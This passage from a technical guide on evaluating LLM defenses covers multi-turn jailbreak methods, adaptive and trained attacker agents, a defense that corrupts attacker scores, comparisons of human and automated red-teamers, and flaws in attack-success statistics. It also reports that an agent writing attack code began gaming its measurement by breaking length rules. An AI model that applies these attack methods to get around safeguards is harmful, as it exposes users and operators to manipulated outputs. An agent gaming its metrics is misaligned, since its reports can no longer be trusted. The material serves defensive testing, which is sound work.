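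Attempts in a real conversation are not independent, which can lower or raise the attacker's chance of success. If the model always gives the same answer to a particular message, sending it again is useless, and an attacker who never rewords anything still has only a 0.1% chance of success. An attacker who refines messages can do better than in the example if a reply reveals why a message failed. A model that has accepted two steps may also be more willing to accept the third.

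### Evidence for feedback

Jain and colleagues ran contests in which attackers almost never won in the first round but did much better within 15 rounds. At ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, they reported a success rate within 15 rounds of 8.3% to 19.0%, slightly higher than the final figures given earlier.

The extra attempts alone might explain this rise. Across all three targets, only 3 of 945 contests ended with a success in the first round. If every round had that same chance of success, 15 rounds would give a success rate of about 4.7%, well below the 11.4% that Jain and colleagues observed. But with only three successes, the true first-round rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%, which would give about 13% over 15 rounds without any learning.

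The control experiment is much better evidence, because it gave every attacker the same number of attempts, and only those with a record of earlier attempts won. In two of the 13 wins, the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired, which arguably did no harm, but excluding those still leaves a clear difference of 11 wins to none. With the record, Claude Opus 4.6 won 11 of its 18 contests and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18, so feedback seems to have helped Claude much more.

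The record contained the attacker's own messages, the target's replies and feedback from the automatic check. The experiment can't show which of these caused the difference. An attacker without a record may write nearly the same message 15 times, and a list of its past messages might be enough to prevent that, even without the replies. A real attacker might also not see the result of the check.

Li and colleagues compared three versions of X-Teaming with the same number of turns and retries. One version followed a single plan. Another had several plans and used a numerical score to choose among them. In the third, a language model read the whole conversation and decided what to do. The table shows how many of 100 harmful goals each version achieved:

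| Attacker | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemini-3.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan | 77 | 54 | 47 | 27 |
| Several plans, chosen by score | 81 | 64 | 60 | 34 |
| Several plans, chosen by a model that reads the conversation | 98 | 82 | 70 | 47 |

The first increase could come from having more plans, from the score, or from both. The second is easier to interpret because the second and third attackers both had several plans and some feedback. The third attacker, which read the conversation, achieved 10 to 18 more goals per target. But it also used a language model to make its decisions, and that model might have chosen better plans without seeing any replies. Li and colleagues present this as a comparison of whole configurations, not of single components. The attacker with a single plan also did quite well, at least against the three older targets.

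Another of their experiments suggests why an attacker would want to see how a particular target reacts. They tried several fixed schedules for making questions more severe, each with the same number of steps and the same final severity. One schedule succeeded 96% of the time against Llama-3 but only 28% against Qwen2. Another succeeded 68% of the time against Llama-3 and 100% against Qwen2. An attacker who had to commit to one schedule could therefore choose badly. The experiment doesn't measure learning, because the schedules didn't change in response to the target's replies, and both models date from 2024.

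The gradual attack in the comparison described at the start was Foot-in-the-Door, which plans its messages in advance and changes them mainly when the model refuses. Much of its large advantage over repeated requests could come from a good plan, so the result is weaker evidence that feedback helps an attacker than it may seem.

### Attacks that ignore the replies

In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that writes its entire script at once and sends it regardless of how the target replies. They give two reasons for ignoring replies. First, every extra turn multiplies the number of possible conversations, which makes a good attack harder to find. Second, if the target politely changes the subject, an attacker that responds to replies may follow it into a harmless discussion, and the attack fails without the target ever refusing.

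With one attempt per goal, SEMA succeeded 80.1% of the time on average against three models on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests. This is strong evidence that an attacker can break some models without seeing their replies during the attack.

However, SEMA's attacker got plenty of feedback during training. It wrote scripts, a practice model answered them, and another model scored the final answer. Harmful, detailed answers that still served the original goal scored higher. Reinforcement learning then made higher-scoring scripts more likely. The practice model in the main experiments was Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the test targets. Isolating the value of replies would require training the same attacker twice, once with access to them and once without.

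*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced M2S, or "multi-turn to single-turn", a method that automatically rearranges the user's messages from a conversation into a single prompt. The researchers applied it to conversations in which people had already jailbroken a model. The resulting prompts succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points.

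The comparison favors the single prompts because Ha and colleagues took the best result from three ways of rearranging each conversation, while the original got one try. The four chat models they tested were released in 2024. The more important limitation is that people had written the original messages in response to a model's replies, over dozens of professional red-teaming sessions. M2S shows that an attacker can deliver a finished attack without feedback, but it can't show that anyone would have found the attack without feedback.

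Zhang and colleagues tested repeated attempts more directly by comparing two generators with the same refinement and flow control. Crescendo's follows one fixed strategy but writes somewhat different messages each time, while X-Teaming's uses a new strategy for each run. Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within the first few runs and X-Teaming's improved more slowly, but they ended with about the same success rate. Running one good strategy repeatedly can therefore work as well as inventing many. Both generators read the target's replies throughout, though, so the result provides little evidence about whether an attacker needs those replies.

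### Finding an attack and delivering it

An attacker may need feedback to find a set of messages that works, but not to use it afterwards. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how much of a conversation an attack still needs once someone has found it. They removed the earliest messages, sent the remaining ones unchanged in a new conversation, and let the target write new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of messages that still gets the attacker as far as before:

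$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\left\{k : \tilde{v}_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon\right\}$$

Here *vⱼ* is the attack's score at turn *j* of the original conversation, *ṽⱼ,ₖ* is the score after replaying only the last *k* messages up to that turn, and *ε* is the tolerated drop in score. In 111 successful five-turn attacks, the effective horizon averaged 51% of the messages. The early messages may still have been necessary, because the replies to them may have led the attacker to the later ones.

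*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure from a different method, which removes one exchange at a time from successful attacks and has the target answer the final message again. For 52.9% of the exchanges, the attack still worked when that exchange alone was removed. Which exchanges mattered depended on the target. After an early refusal, attacks could recover against Qwen2.5-7B but rarely did against gpt-oss-20b.

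Keeping messages that an attack no longer needs can make it less likely to succeed. Wei and colleagues gave failed X-Teaming attacks five more turns against six models. Continuing from where the attack had ended raised the success rate by 8.8 percentage points on average. Going back to the most successful turn raised it by 10.5 points, and going back to that turn while keeping only the messages it depended on raised it by 17.4. On GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newer targets, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 22.0% when the attack continued from its end and to 33.9% with the shortened history.

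This fits the results of Jain and colleagues, whose targets were much harder to break when they kept earlier failures in memory. It also suggests that real attackers can benefit from the rollback assumed in the three-step example. But working out which messages to keep takes extra replays, and a fair test has to count them against the attack budget.

A tester who wants to know how much feedback helps against a particular defense could give four attackers the same number of queries:

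- One sends the same script again and again.
- One writes a new script each time without seeing any results.
- One is told only whether each message got through.
- One reads every reply in full.

Comparing the two scripted attackers shows how much variety helps. The other comparisons show how much an attacker gains from a yes or no and from the text of the replies. All four should start with the same model and strategy, and each should keep a list of its own past messages so that the attackers that can't see replies don't lose merely because they repeat themselves.

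### Corrupting the attacker's feedback

A defender can try to corrupt the feedback an attacker depends on. Many automated attackers use a separate model to score each reply for harmfulness, then build on the messages that got the highest scores. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a defense that rewrites the target's replies before the attacker gets them. It aims to keep each reply's meaning while making it look more harmful to a scoring model. A second model checks that the original and the rewrite imply each other, and D-Judge tries again if the check fails.

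A false top score for a harmless reply may cause the attacker to stop early. If the attacker keeps going, it builds on messages that made no real progress. Rewriting only the first reply substantially reduced X-Teaming's success rate.

D-Judge reduced the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o from 58.3% to 8.6%. The best of the ten existing defenses in the comparison, a filter, reduced it to 40.4%. Gong and colleagues scored the original replies, not the rewritten ones, so the rewrites could not improve D-Judge's results by misleading the test's own judge.

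The harm to ordinary users was moderate. On MT-Bench, where a model grades answers to harmless requests out of 10, the average fell from 8.99 to 8.34, though the rewriting may itself affect how that model grades. Scores hardly changed on a test of whether answers follow precise instructions. Neither test measures whether honest people get less careful answers to questions about risky subjects, which could happen because the rewriting model is instructed to remove warnings and hedges.

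The five attacks were also unusually dependent on scores. To standardize the test, Gong and colleagues gave all of them score-guided flow control, which only X-Teaming had in the earlier classification. The other four originally relied on refusals or on similarity to the goal, so D-Judge might do less well against their original versions.

Gong and colleagues did test some attackers that adjusted to the defense. The results below are all for X-Teaming against GPT-4o. The last three rows use a different scoring prompt, so they aren't directly comparable to the first three.

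| Attacker | Success without D-Judge | Success with D-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 73.0% | 17.0% |
| Tells its scoring model that replies may be rewritten | 72.2% | 17.0% |
| Continues after a top score | 73.0% | 30.8% |
| Uses GPT-4o to score replies | 51.6% | 6.4% |
| Uses Gemini 3 Flash to score replies | 59.8% | 25.3% |
| Uses GPT-5.4 to score replies | 65.2% | 34.8% |

Warning the scoring model didn't help, but continuing after a top score nearly doubled the success rate, so much of the protection came from attackers stopping too soon. A person would not make that mistake, because they would notice that the reply didn't contain what they wanted. The choice of scoring model also mattered a great deal. The researchers tested these changes separately, but a determined attacker would combine them and look for others.

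### Removing a weakness or hiding it

D-Judge doesn't change the target model. It rewords the model's answers but keeps their meaning, so a single prompt that already works still gets a harmful answer, and D-Judge can't reduce its success rate. D-Judge did make a working prompt harder to find for two attacks that use scores to search for one, reducing PAIR's success rate from 64% to 30% and TAP's from 80.2% to 36%.

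This closely resembles gradient masking in image classifiers. Gong and colleagues accept that D-Judge is unlikely to work against attacks optimized on other models. SEMA and the prompts M2S produces are both attacks of that kind.

Hiding a weakness can still be useful. Attacks often don't transfer well between models, as the replays by Jain and colleagues showed, so someone who can't practice on a similar model may have to learn from the defended one. Every misleading score then wastes some of that person's time and queries. D-Judge also improved on the results of Circuit Breakers, one of the training defenses, when the researchers combined the two. But a developer who relies on D-Judge should claim that it makes attacks harder to find, not that the model has stopped giving harmful answers.

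Several tests can distinguish the two claims. The simplest is to develop attacks on an undefended copy of the model, then send the same messages to the model with and without the defense. If the success rates are about the same, the weakness is still there. For an attack with several turns, the tester should let the model write new replies each time, because those replies become part of the conversation and could affect what the model does next.

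The tester can also give the attacker feedback that the defense can't alter. In the shop's case, the attacker can check whether the refund has arrived, which doesn't depend on how the assistant's reply is worded. When the attacker is after a forbidden text, people can read the replies, or a model can check them for specific facts instead of rating how harmful they sound. Testers who know how D-Judge works could also train a scoring model on rewritten replies. If the attack works again under any of these conditions, the defense had only distorted the attacker's scores and hadn't made the model harder to manipulate.

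Finally, the tester should compare the learning attacker with one that sends varied scripts without adapting to the replies, giving both the same number of queries. If the learning attacker does worse, its feedback is probably misleading it. This may have happened in Google's tests of Gemini 2.0, although nobody had designed those defenses to mislead an attacker.

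## Choosing automated red-team agents and human testers

Once the shop has a threat model, it has to decide who will attack its assistant. It could instruct an ordinary language model to play a dishonest customer, run a program that explores many conversations, train a model specifically to attack the assistant, or pay people to do it. If it picks an attacker that is too weak, nearly every attack will fail and the defense will look strong even if it isn't.

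### Four kinds of automated attacker

Crescendo is an example of the simplest kind, a prompted model. It uses an existing language model with written instructions and no additional training. It holds one continuous conversation with the target, writing each message after reading the last reply and gradually making its requests more serious. A judge model scores the replies, and Crescendo rewords its message when the target refuses. This requires only a chat window and a capable model. But every conversation follows the same general plan, so Crescendo may miss weaknesses that require a different one.

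A tree search tries several continuations and keeps the promising ones. TAP does this with single prompts. Tempest, an attacker from 2025, does it with whole conversations. At each turn it writes several possible next messages, gets a reply to each, and continues from the replies that gave away the most. It can't follow every branch, because *b* messages per turn over *T* turns produce *bᵀ* conversations. With three messages per turn and seven turns, that is 2,187. If the search keeps only the best *w* branches after each turn, the cost is much lower:

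$$\text{queries} \le w \cdot b \cdot T$$

Keeping three branches takes at most 63 queries, but the search may drop a branch that would have succeeded later because its early replies look useless. Branching is also harder in the shop's chat, where customers can't edit earlier messages. An attacker would have to open a new chat for each branch and repeat the conversation up to where the branch starts, and the assistant might not answer the same way again.

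X-Teaming divides the work among several models. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which adapted it for a comparison of attacks, describes its planning, optimization and verification stages. The verifier scores each reply from 1 to 5 and explains the score. If a message falls short, the system can revise it up to four times per turn with TextGrad, which uses a model's written criticism roughly as PGD uses a gradient. By default, a conversation lasts seven turns. X-Teaming depends heavily on the verifier, and D-Judge, the defense that rewrites replies to mislead scoring models, stopped most of X-Teaming's attacks.

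Reinforcement learning changes the attacker itself. In the version that Nasr and colleagues used, a session consisted of five attempts, each written after seeing the previous output and score, and the session's result *R* was the best of the five scores. The attacker ran 32 sessions for each goal. The usual form of the training method they chose, GRPO, compares each session with the rest of its group:

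$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_{32})}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_{32})}$$

Training makes the messages in session *i* more likely if *Aᵢ* is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all 32 sessions fail equally badly, every numerator is zero and the attacker learns nothing, so it needs some partial success to get started. The attacker may also learn to exploit the score. Against StruQ, it learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo the phrase. This earned a high score but provided little evidence about the defense.

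| Attacker | What it optimizes | What it needs | How it can miss a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model (Crescendo) | The next message | Chat access and a capable model | Keeps to one plan, or refuses to attack |
| Tree search (Tempest, TAP) | The choice among branches | Many queries, and freedom to branch or restart | Drops a branch too early |
| Team of agents (X-Teaming) | Plans and wording, guided by scores | Several model calls per message and a reliable scorer | Follows wrong scores |
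| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Its own parameters | A model its owner can train, and a great many sessions | Never gets a partial success, or exploits the score |

Training can also be simpler. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, had small models write scripts of two to six messages, tested the scripts on five other models, and trained the small models further on the scripts that worked. In a test with Mistral 7B, prompting alone gave a success rate of 2%, and training raised it to 25%. The gap arises partly because models with safety training often refuse to write attacks, or write something that doesn't serve the goal. A tester who doesn't read the transcripts could easily mistake the attacker's refusals for resistance by the target.

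### How success varies with the attacker's strength

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. The researchers first trained the attackers to stop refusing, so that refusals would not distort the comparison. Each attacker used four published methods, including Crescendo and TAP, on 50 goals from HarmBench, and the researchers kept the best result for each pair. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

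For any one target, they modeled the success rate *p* as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta\,\delta$$

where *δ* is the attacker's lead over the target in MMLU-Pro score, converted to the same logarithmic scale, and *α* and *β* are numbers fitted to that target. The result is an S-shaped curve. Success falls gradually as the target catches up with the attacker, then quickly once the target is ahead. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than the curve predicts, which suggests that heavy safety training can make up for lower capability.

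This matters for anyone who reuses a test. If the shop upgrades its assistant to a newer model and runs last year's attacker against it, the attacker's success rate may fall only because the new model is more capable than the attacker. The lower rate would then understate the risk from real attackers, who will have upgraded too.

Panfilov and colleagues also used the curve to predict that human testers will become less effective as models improve. They represented a person as an attacker who scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, but that score is a doubtful stand-in for skill at manipulation. In their own data, an attacker's success was more closely related to its scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and mathematics. People can also use new models to help them attack.

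A generally capable model isn't necessarily a good attacker. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models a system prompt and let them attack nine other models in ten-turn conversations. The table shows the share of 70 harmful goals that each attacker fully achieved on at least one target.

| Attacker | Goals achieved | What limited it |
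|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | Often stopped after one success, sometimes by refusing to go on |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | Kept asking for more |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | Usually stopped after one success |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | Often told the target its plan, or began arguing against the jailbreak |

Testing with only Qwen3 would have made the nine targets look far safer than they were. Together, the four attackers achieved 68 of the 70 goals, but a goal counted if any attacker achieved it against any target. Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant target, fully complied on only two goals.

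When Hagendorff and colleagues put the 70 requests to the targets directly, no target gave a fully harmful answer to more than about 4% of them. This confirms that the attackers made a difference. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from persuasion, because each request had only one chance to succeed when asked directly, but 40 chances in total when four attackers had ten turns each.

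Newer models show the same general pattern. In a November 2026 study that used swarms of agents to plant instructions, Kurakin and colleagues compared several models as attackers against Gemini 4 Argon. They gave every attacker the same fixed set of strategies, so the results reflect how well each model used them. Models that were better at finding and exploiting flaws in source code were mostly also better at prompt injection. Social knowledge may therefore help attackers more in conversation, and technical knowledge may help them more against agents that use tools.

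*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports tests of automated attackers against three strong models released this year. The attackers pursued 7,826 harmful goals in hundreds of thousands of attempts, and a success counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it. The targets resisted most attacks, but the attackers still obtained 1,315 harmful replies from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, with no human expert involved. Adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining weaknesses, but the models differed mainly in how well they resisted persuasion, so a tester who used only adaptive search would have missed much of that difference.

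### Scale AI's human testers in 2024

The best-known evidence for using human testers comes from a Scale AI paper, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Experienced testers, most of whom had worked on at least three leading models before release, attacked four defenses built on Llama 3 8B. They pursued 240 HarmBench goals through an ordinary chat window, and each tester had 30 minutes per goal.

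If the first tester succeeded only partly, a second tester started without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked the claimed successes, and a third tester could try if the reviewer rejected one. GPT-4o then made a final check. For comparison, the team ran six automated attacks and counted a goal as achieved if any of them succeeded.

| Defense | People | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
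|---|---|---|---|
| RR, the method behind Circuit Breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' figure) | 0% (developers' figure) |

On the three defenses where the team ran both kinds of attack, human testers' success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than those of the combined automated attacks. CYGNET's developers had reported that no automated attack succeeded against it, but human testers broke it on 70.4% of the goals. That gap is less certain because nobody reran the automated attacks on CYGNET under the same conditions. CYGNET was also easier for people to break than RR, although its reported results against automated attacks were better. Automated attack success rates can therefore rank defenses in the wrong order.

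The study shows clearly that the four defenses were weak. It can't show that people are better attackers than programs, because several things differed at once:

- The people could hold a conversation, but all six programs attacked in a single turn.
- Up to three people could spend a total of 90 minutes on a goal, with no limit on messages. That allows as much as 360 hours per defense. The programs ran with default settings.
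- The people could change how randomly the model chose its words.
- Two of the programs had full access to the model's internals, which the people did not.

About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but this doesn't show that the extra turns were necessary, because people who are allowed several turns tend to use them. The single prompts that Ha and colleagues made from these conversations often worked better than the originals, so the extra turns may have mattered mainly for finding an attack. To separate these effects, a study would need to have both people and programs attack in one turn and in many, at similar cost. Li, Han and colleagues left out Crescendo because its code was not available. The automated conversations that Hagendorff and colleagues ran a year later suggest that including Crescendo could have narrowed the gap between human and automated attacks.

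The Scale AI team also tried to recover dangerous biology knowledge from a model trained to forget it. The testers had little relevant training and found 30 minutes too short, so the team allowed 240 hours in total for 43 questions. The testers still outperformed the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points, but did less well than on the other goals. Testers who knew the subject might have done better.

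### People and programs on the same scenarios

Nasr and colleagues made a closer comparison in 2025, using 29 prompt injection scenarios that both their search program and the people in their competition attempted. The program succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries. At least one person succeeded on every scenario.

Much of that difference comes from the number of attempts. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario, while the search ran once, without restarts. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time.

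Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on about 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The people had less information, since they weren't told which defense they faced, while the search had access to the filters' confidence scores. So the best person was about as good as one run of the search, and a large crowd was much better than either.

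A crowd's average success rate is hard to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of people's submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard, a filter. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. The competition gave prizes for the shortest successful text, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting new versions, and the two groups of submissions probably came from different mixes of people. A better measure is how many goals at least one person achieved.

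Automated attackers have improved since then. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained through self-play, practicing against defending models. On attacks from a 2025 prompt injection competition, it succeeded far more often on average than human red-teamers and leading models given only instructions. The 2025 comparison therefore can't be treated as proof that people always find more. But in prompt injection, an automated attacker has a clear goal and quickly learns whether an attack worked. It is less certain to have the same advantage in a long conversation with a monitored assistant.

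### What a second attacker adds

Different attackers miss different weaknesses. The Scale AI team found that harassment goals were harder for programs than for people, but gradient attacks can find strings that nobody would think to type. This is a good argument for combining attackers, although the most striking figure in its favor is weaker evidence than it looks.

Jain and colleagues reported at ICML 2026 that three leading models together found up to 2.4 times as many unique successful attacks as the best one alone. The full paper gives slightly lower ratios:

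| Target | Best single attacker | All three attackers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 25 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 30 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 53 | 2.2 |

The three attackers together had three times the budget. Two successes counted as different unless they used exactly the same text in the same scenario. The combined totals equal the number of contests the attackers won, so no two winning texts were identical. If the best attacker had run three times as many contests at the same success rate, again without repeating itself, it would have found about 45, 48 and 72 successes, more than the three found together. The ratio therefore shows that more attacking finds more successes, not that a mixture of attackers beats a longer run of the best one.

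The Scale AI results are better evidence, because they count each goal only once. Against DERTA, the best automated attack achieved 35.0% of the goals and all six together achieved 68.3%, so many of the goals that the best attack missed were within reach of another. Here too the combination had more resources than any single attack. A fair comparison divides the same total budget *B* in two ways:

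$$\text{gain} = \left|\bigcup_{j=1}^{k} G_j(B/k)\right| - \max_j \left|G_j(B)\right|$$

*Gⱼ*(*B*) is the set of goals that attacker *j* achieves with budget *B*, and *k* is the number of attackers. If the gain is positive, the mixture of attackers achieved more goals than the best single attacker did with the whole budget. Testers usually don't know in advance which attacker will be best, so a mixture can be sensible even if the gain is slightly negative.

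### Agents that write adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Automated attacks at the time, such as AutoAttack, were fixed programs, but a coding agent can read a defense's code, write an attack for it, and revise the attack based on the result.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break defenses for image classifiers. It included 51 working implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. An attack counted as a success if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The best agent on the published defenses, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 (21%). An agent running on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified ones (75%).

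The agents had to complete four steps, and the best agent failed on some defenses at each one. It got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22. A single gradient step worked against 13, and full PGD against 11. When a defense had masked gradients, the agent never found the correct fix, even though BPDA and similar methods had solved this problem years before. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, so some failures had nothing to do with the strength of the defense. The 21% success rate dates from early 2025 and the models are now several generations old, so it is a starting point rather than a limit.

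By 2026, agents were improving on the attacks that researchers had written. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that had a library of more than 30 published methods for finding attack strings, and a fixed amount of computing for each trial. The agents wrote and revised the programs that search for the strings, rather than the strings themselves. One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best published method got 47.5% of 40 harmful requests past it. In two separate runs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced methods that got 75% and 80% past. The researchers picked the best version from each run by its test result, which inflates those figures somewhat, but the published method they used for comparison was also the best of 33.

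The agents' methods, developed on unrelated models, also reached a 100% success rate against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. The best tuned version of a published method reached 82%. Most of the improvement came from combining published ideas and adjusting their settings, and agents without the library did far worse. Late in one run, Claude began to game the measurement, for example by using longer strings than the rules allowed. This improved its training score but not its results on new requests.

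*AutoRISE* (2026) supports the idea that a red-team agent is more effective when it can rewrite the attack. An agent that could only adjust settings did worst, one that could choose from a library of strategies did better, and one that could rewrite the whole attack program did best. Its strategies worked on models from five families.

The claim from 2020 is therefore no longer true as a general rule. Agents can write new attacks on published defenses, and some are better than any that people had published. However, the attack on MetaSecAlign was more like an improved general-purpose attack than one designed for that defense. Neither AutoAdvExBench nor Claudini involved a conversation, and Claudini's methods need full access to the model. *Claudini* proposes that every new defense should have to survive an agent of this kind, which is reasonable as a minimum requirement within those limits.

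### A rule for small and large budgets

If the budget is small, the defense's developers should first spend some hours trying to break it themselves, as Nasr and colleagues recommend, because they know best where it might be weak. They should then attack it with one prompted model that reads each reply before writing the next message. The attacking model should be at least as capable as the model under test, have a full description of the defense, and not refuse to write attacks. Running one good strategy several times is enough to start with, since Zhang and colleagues found that this can rival inventing a new strategy for each run.

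Repeated runs are necessary because a single run could make one defense look better than another by chance. When *AMT-X* (2026) repeated the same set of 42 automated attacks, the share that produced complete, usable harmful answers ranged from 66.7% to 78.6%, a difference of five attacks.

Human testers cost more than programs, but the number of goals matters as much as the hourly rate. Testing 240 goals by hand is expensive. The shop only needs to test for one forbidden outcome, and ten people spending half an hour each would take five hours in total, so it can probably afford both human testers and a prompted model.

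With a larger budget, the tester should add attackers that are likely to fail in different ways:

- A prompted attacker from another company's model, which may refuse different requests and try different approaches.
- A tree search or a team of agents, if the threat model allows the extra branches and queries.
- A coding agent that can rewrite the attack program, which is especially useful when the attacker may have a copy of the model.
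- A trained attacker, if the tester can run a great many sessions against the defense or a close copy.
- People with relevant expertise and full details of the defense.

Each new attacker should start with the same budget as the others. If it achieves goals that no other attacker has, more attackers of that kind are worth paying for. If several different new attackers achieve no new goals, the remaining money is better spent on longer runs of the best attacker. A tester who only wants to check a claim that no attack works can stop at the first confirmed success.

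Before trusting any failure, the tester should run the same attacker on the same model without the defense, using the same goals, budget and judge. Let *U* be the set of goals it achieves without the defense and *D* the set it achieves with it. The share of working attacks that the defense stopped is

$$\frac{|U \setminus D|}{|U|}$$

where the top line counts the goals in *U* that are not in *D*. Goals outside *U* are no evidence that the defense works, because the attacker couldn't achieve them anyway. In the twelve-defense study, for example, the search broke only 60 of the 80 scenarios on undefended GPT-5 Mini. If a defended GPT-5 Mini resists the other 20, the defense may have contributed nothing. The tester should also check for goals in *D* that are not in *U*, since a defense can create new weaknesses and results vary between runs.

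If the attacker fails on the undefended model too, the test can't measure what the defense adds. The tester can try a stronger attacker, or put the same defense on a model that is easier to manipulate. The tester can also plant a weakness and see whether the attacker finds it. For example, the shop could secretly instruct a copy of its assistant to skip the one-time code for any customer who mentions a particular kind of problem.

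Success on an undefended model shows that an attacker can manipulate the model, but not that it can adapt to a defense. Running the attacker against a published defense that others have already broken can test this, because an attacker that can't reproduce a known break is unlikely to find a new one.

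## Scoring the attacks and setting the budget

Once the shop has chosen its attackers, it has to decide how long each one may keep trying and who judges whether an attack succeeded. These settings can change the measured attack success rate severalfold, even with the same attack and model.

### The same attacks under different settings

Zhang and colleagues also used MT-JailBench, which they built to swap the modules of an attack, to compare five complete attacks under different budgets and judges. They ran the attacks on four models with 159 HarmBench goals and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals achieved. The generous budget let each attack run as its developers had designed it, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. The tight budget limited every attack to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts after failure.

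The three judges were language models with instructions taken from earlier attacks. Two of them answer yes or no, and the third gives a score out of five. Zhang and colleagues first scored each attack with its own usual judge, then counted a goal only if all three judges agreed. These are the results for GPT-5:

| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Tight budget, own judge | Generous budget, all three judges | Tight budget, all three judges |
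|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

The tight budget alone cut X-Teaming's success rate from 56.6% to 31.8%. Foot-in-the-Door hardly needed the larger budget, but its success rate depended heavily on how it was judged. On GPT-4o, the rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree.

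The ranking of the attacks also changed. Under the original settings, Chain of Attack was the strongest attack on GPT-5 and Crescendo the weakest. With the tight budget and three judges, X-Teaming came first, Crescendo second and Foot-in-the-Door last. Crescendo was the strongest on the other three models. A developer testing GPT-5 with Chain of Attack could report 81% or 11% for the same model, depending on the settings.

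The lowest figures may be too low. Requiring all three judges to agree can only lower the success rate, and it throws out a real success if one judge misses it. An attack may also stop once its own judge scores it a success, when a few more messages would have convinced the others. Small differences may be noise. On GPT-4o, Crescendo did five percentage points better with the tight budget, although a larger budget shouldn't make an attacker weaker.

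### What repeated tries do

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With *p* at 1%, this gives 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. An attack can therefore look much stronger just because it had more tries.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) found this problem in a published comparison of two attacks. One succeeded on 89% of goals and the other, GCG, on 31%. But the first attack was scored on the best of 392 replies for each goal, while GCG was scored on only one. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

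They also tried a very simple attack, which was to send each of 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023. With the model's word choice set to be highly random, at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model, most of the published jailbreaks had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a new attack should at least do better than repeating the request the same number of times.

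Some of the 160 requests were also poor tests. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the companies' rules don't prohibit under any reasonable reading. A test that includes such requests counts ordinary helpfulness as a successful attack.

Real tries are not independent, partly because some goals are much harder than others. In each row of this invented example, 1% of single tries succeed:

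| How the 1% comes about | After 1 try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 1% chance per try | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Half the goals have a 2% chance, the rest none | 1% | 9% | 43% |
| One goal in a hundred always breaks, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The single-try rate doesn't distinguish these cases. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in real data. Making the model's word choice more random left the average single-try success rate at about 20% over most of the range, but more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. This raised the success rate over 49 tries.

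Tries in a conversation also affect one another, as in the three-step example, so an attacker may do better or worse than the formula predicts.

### A curve instead of a single figure

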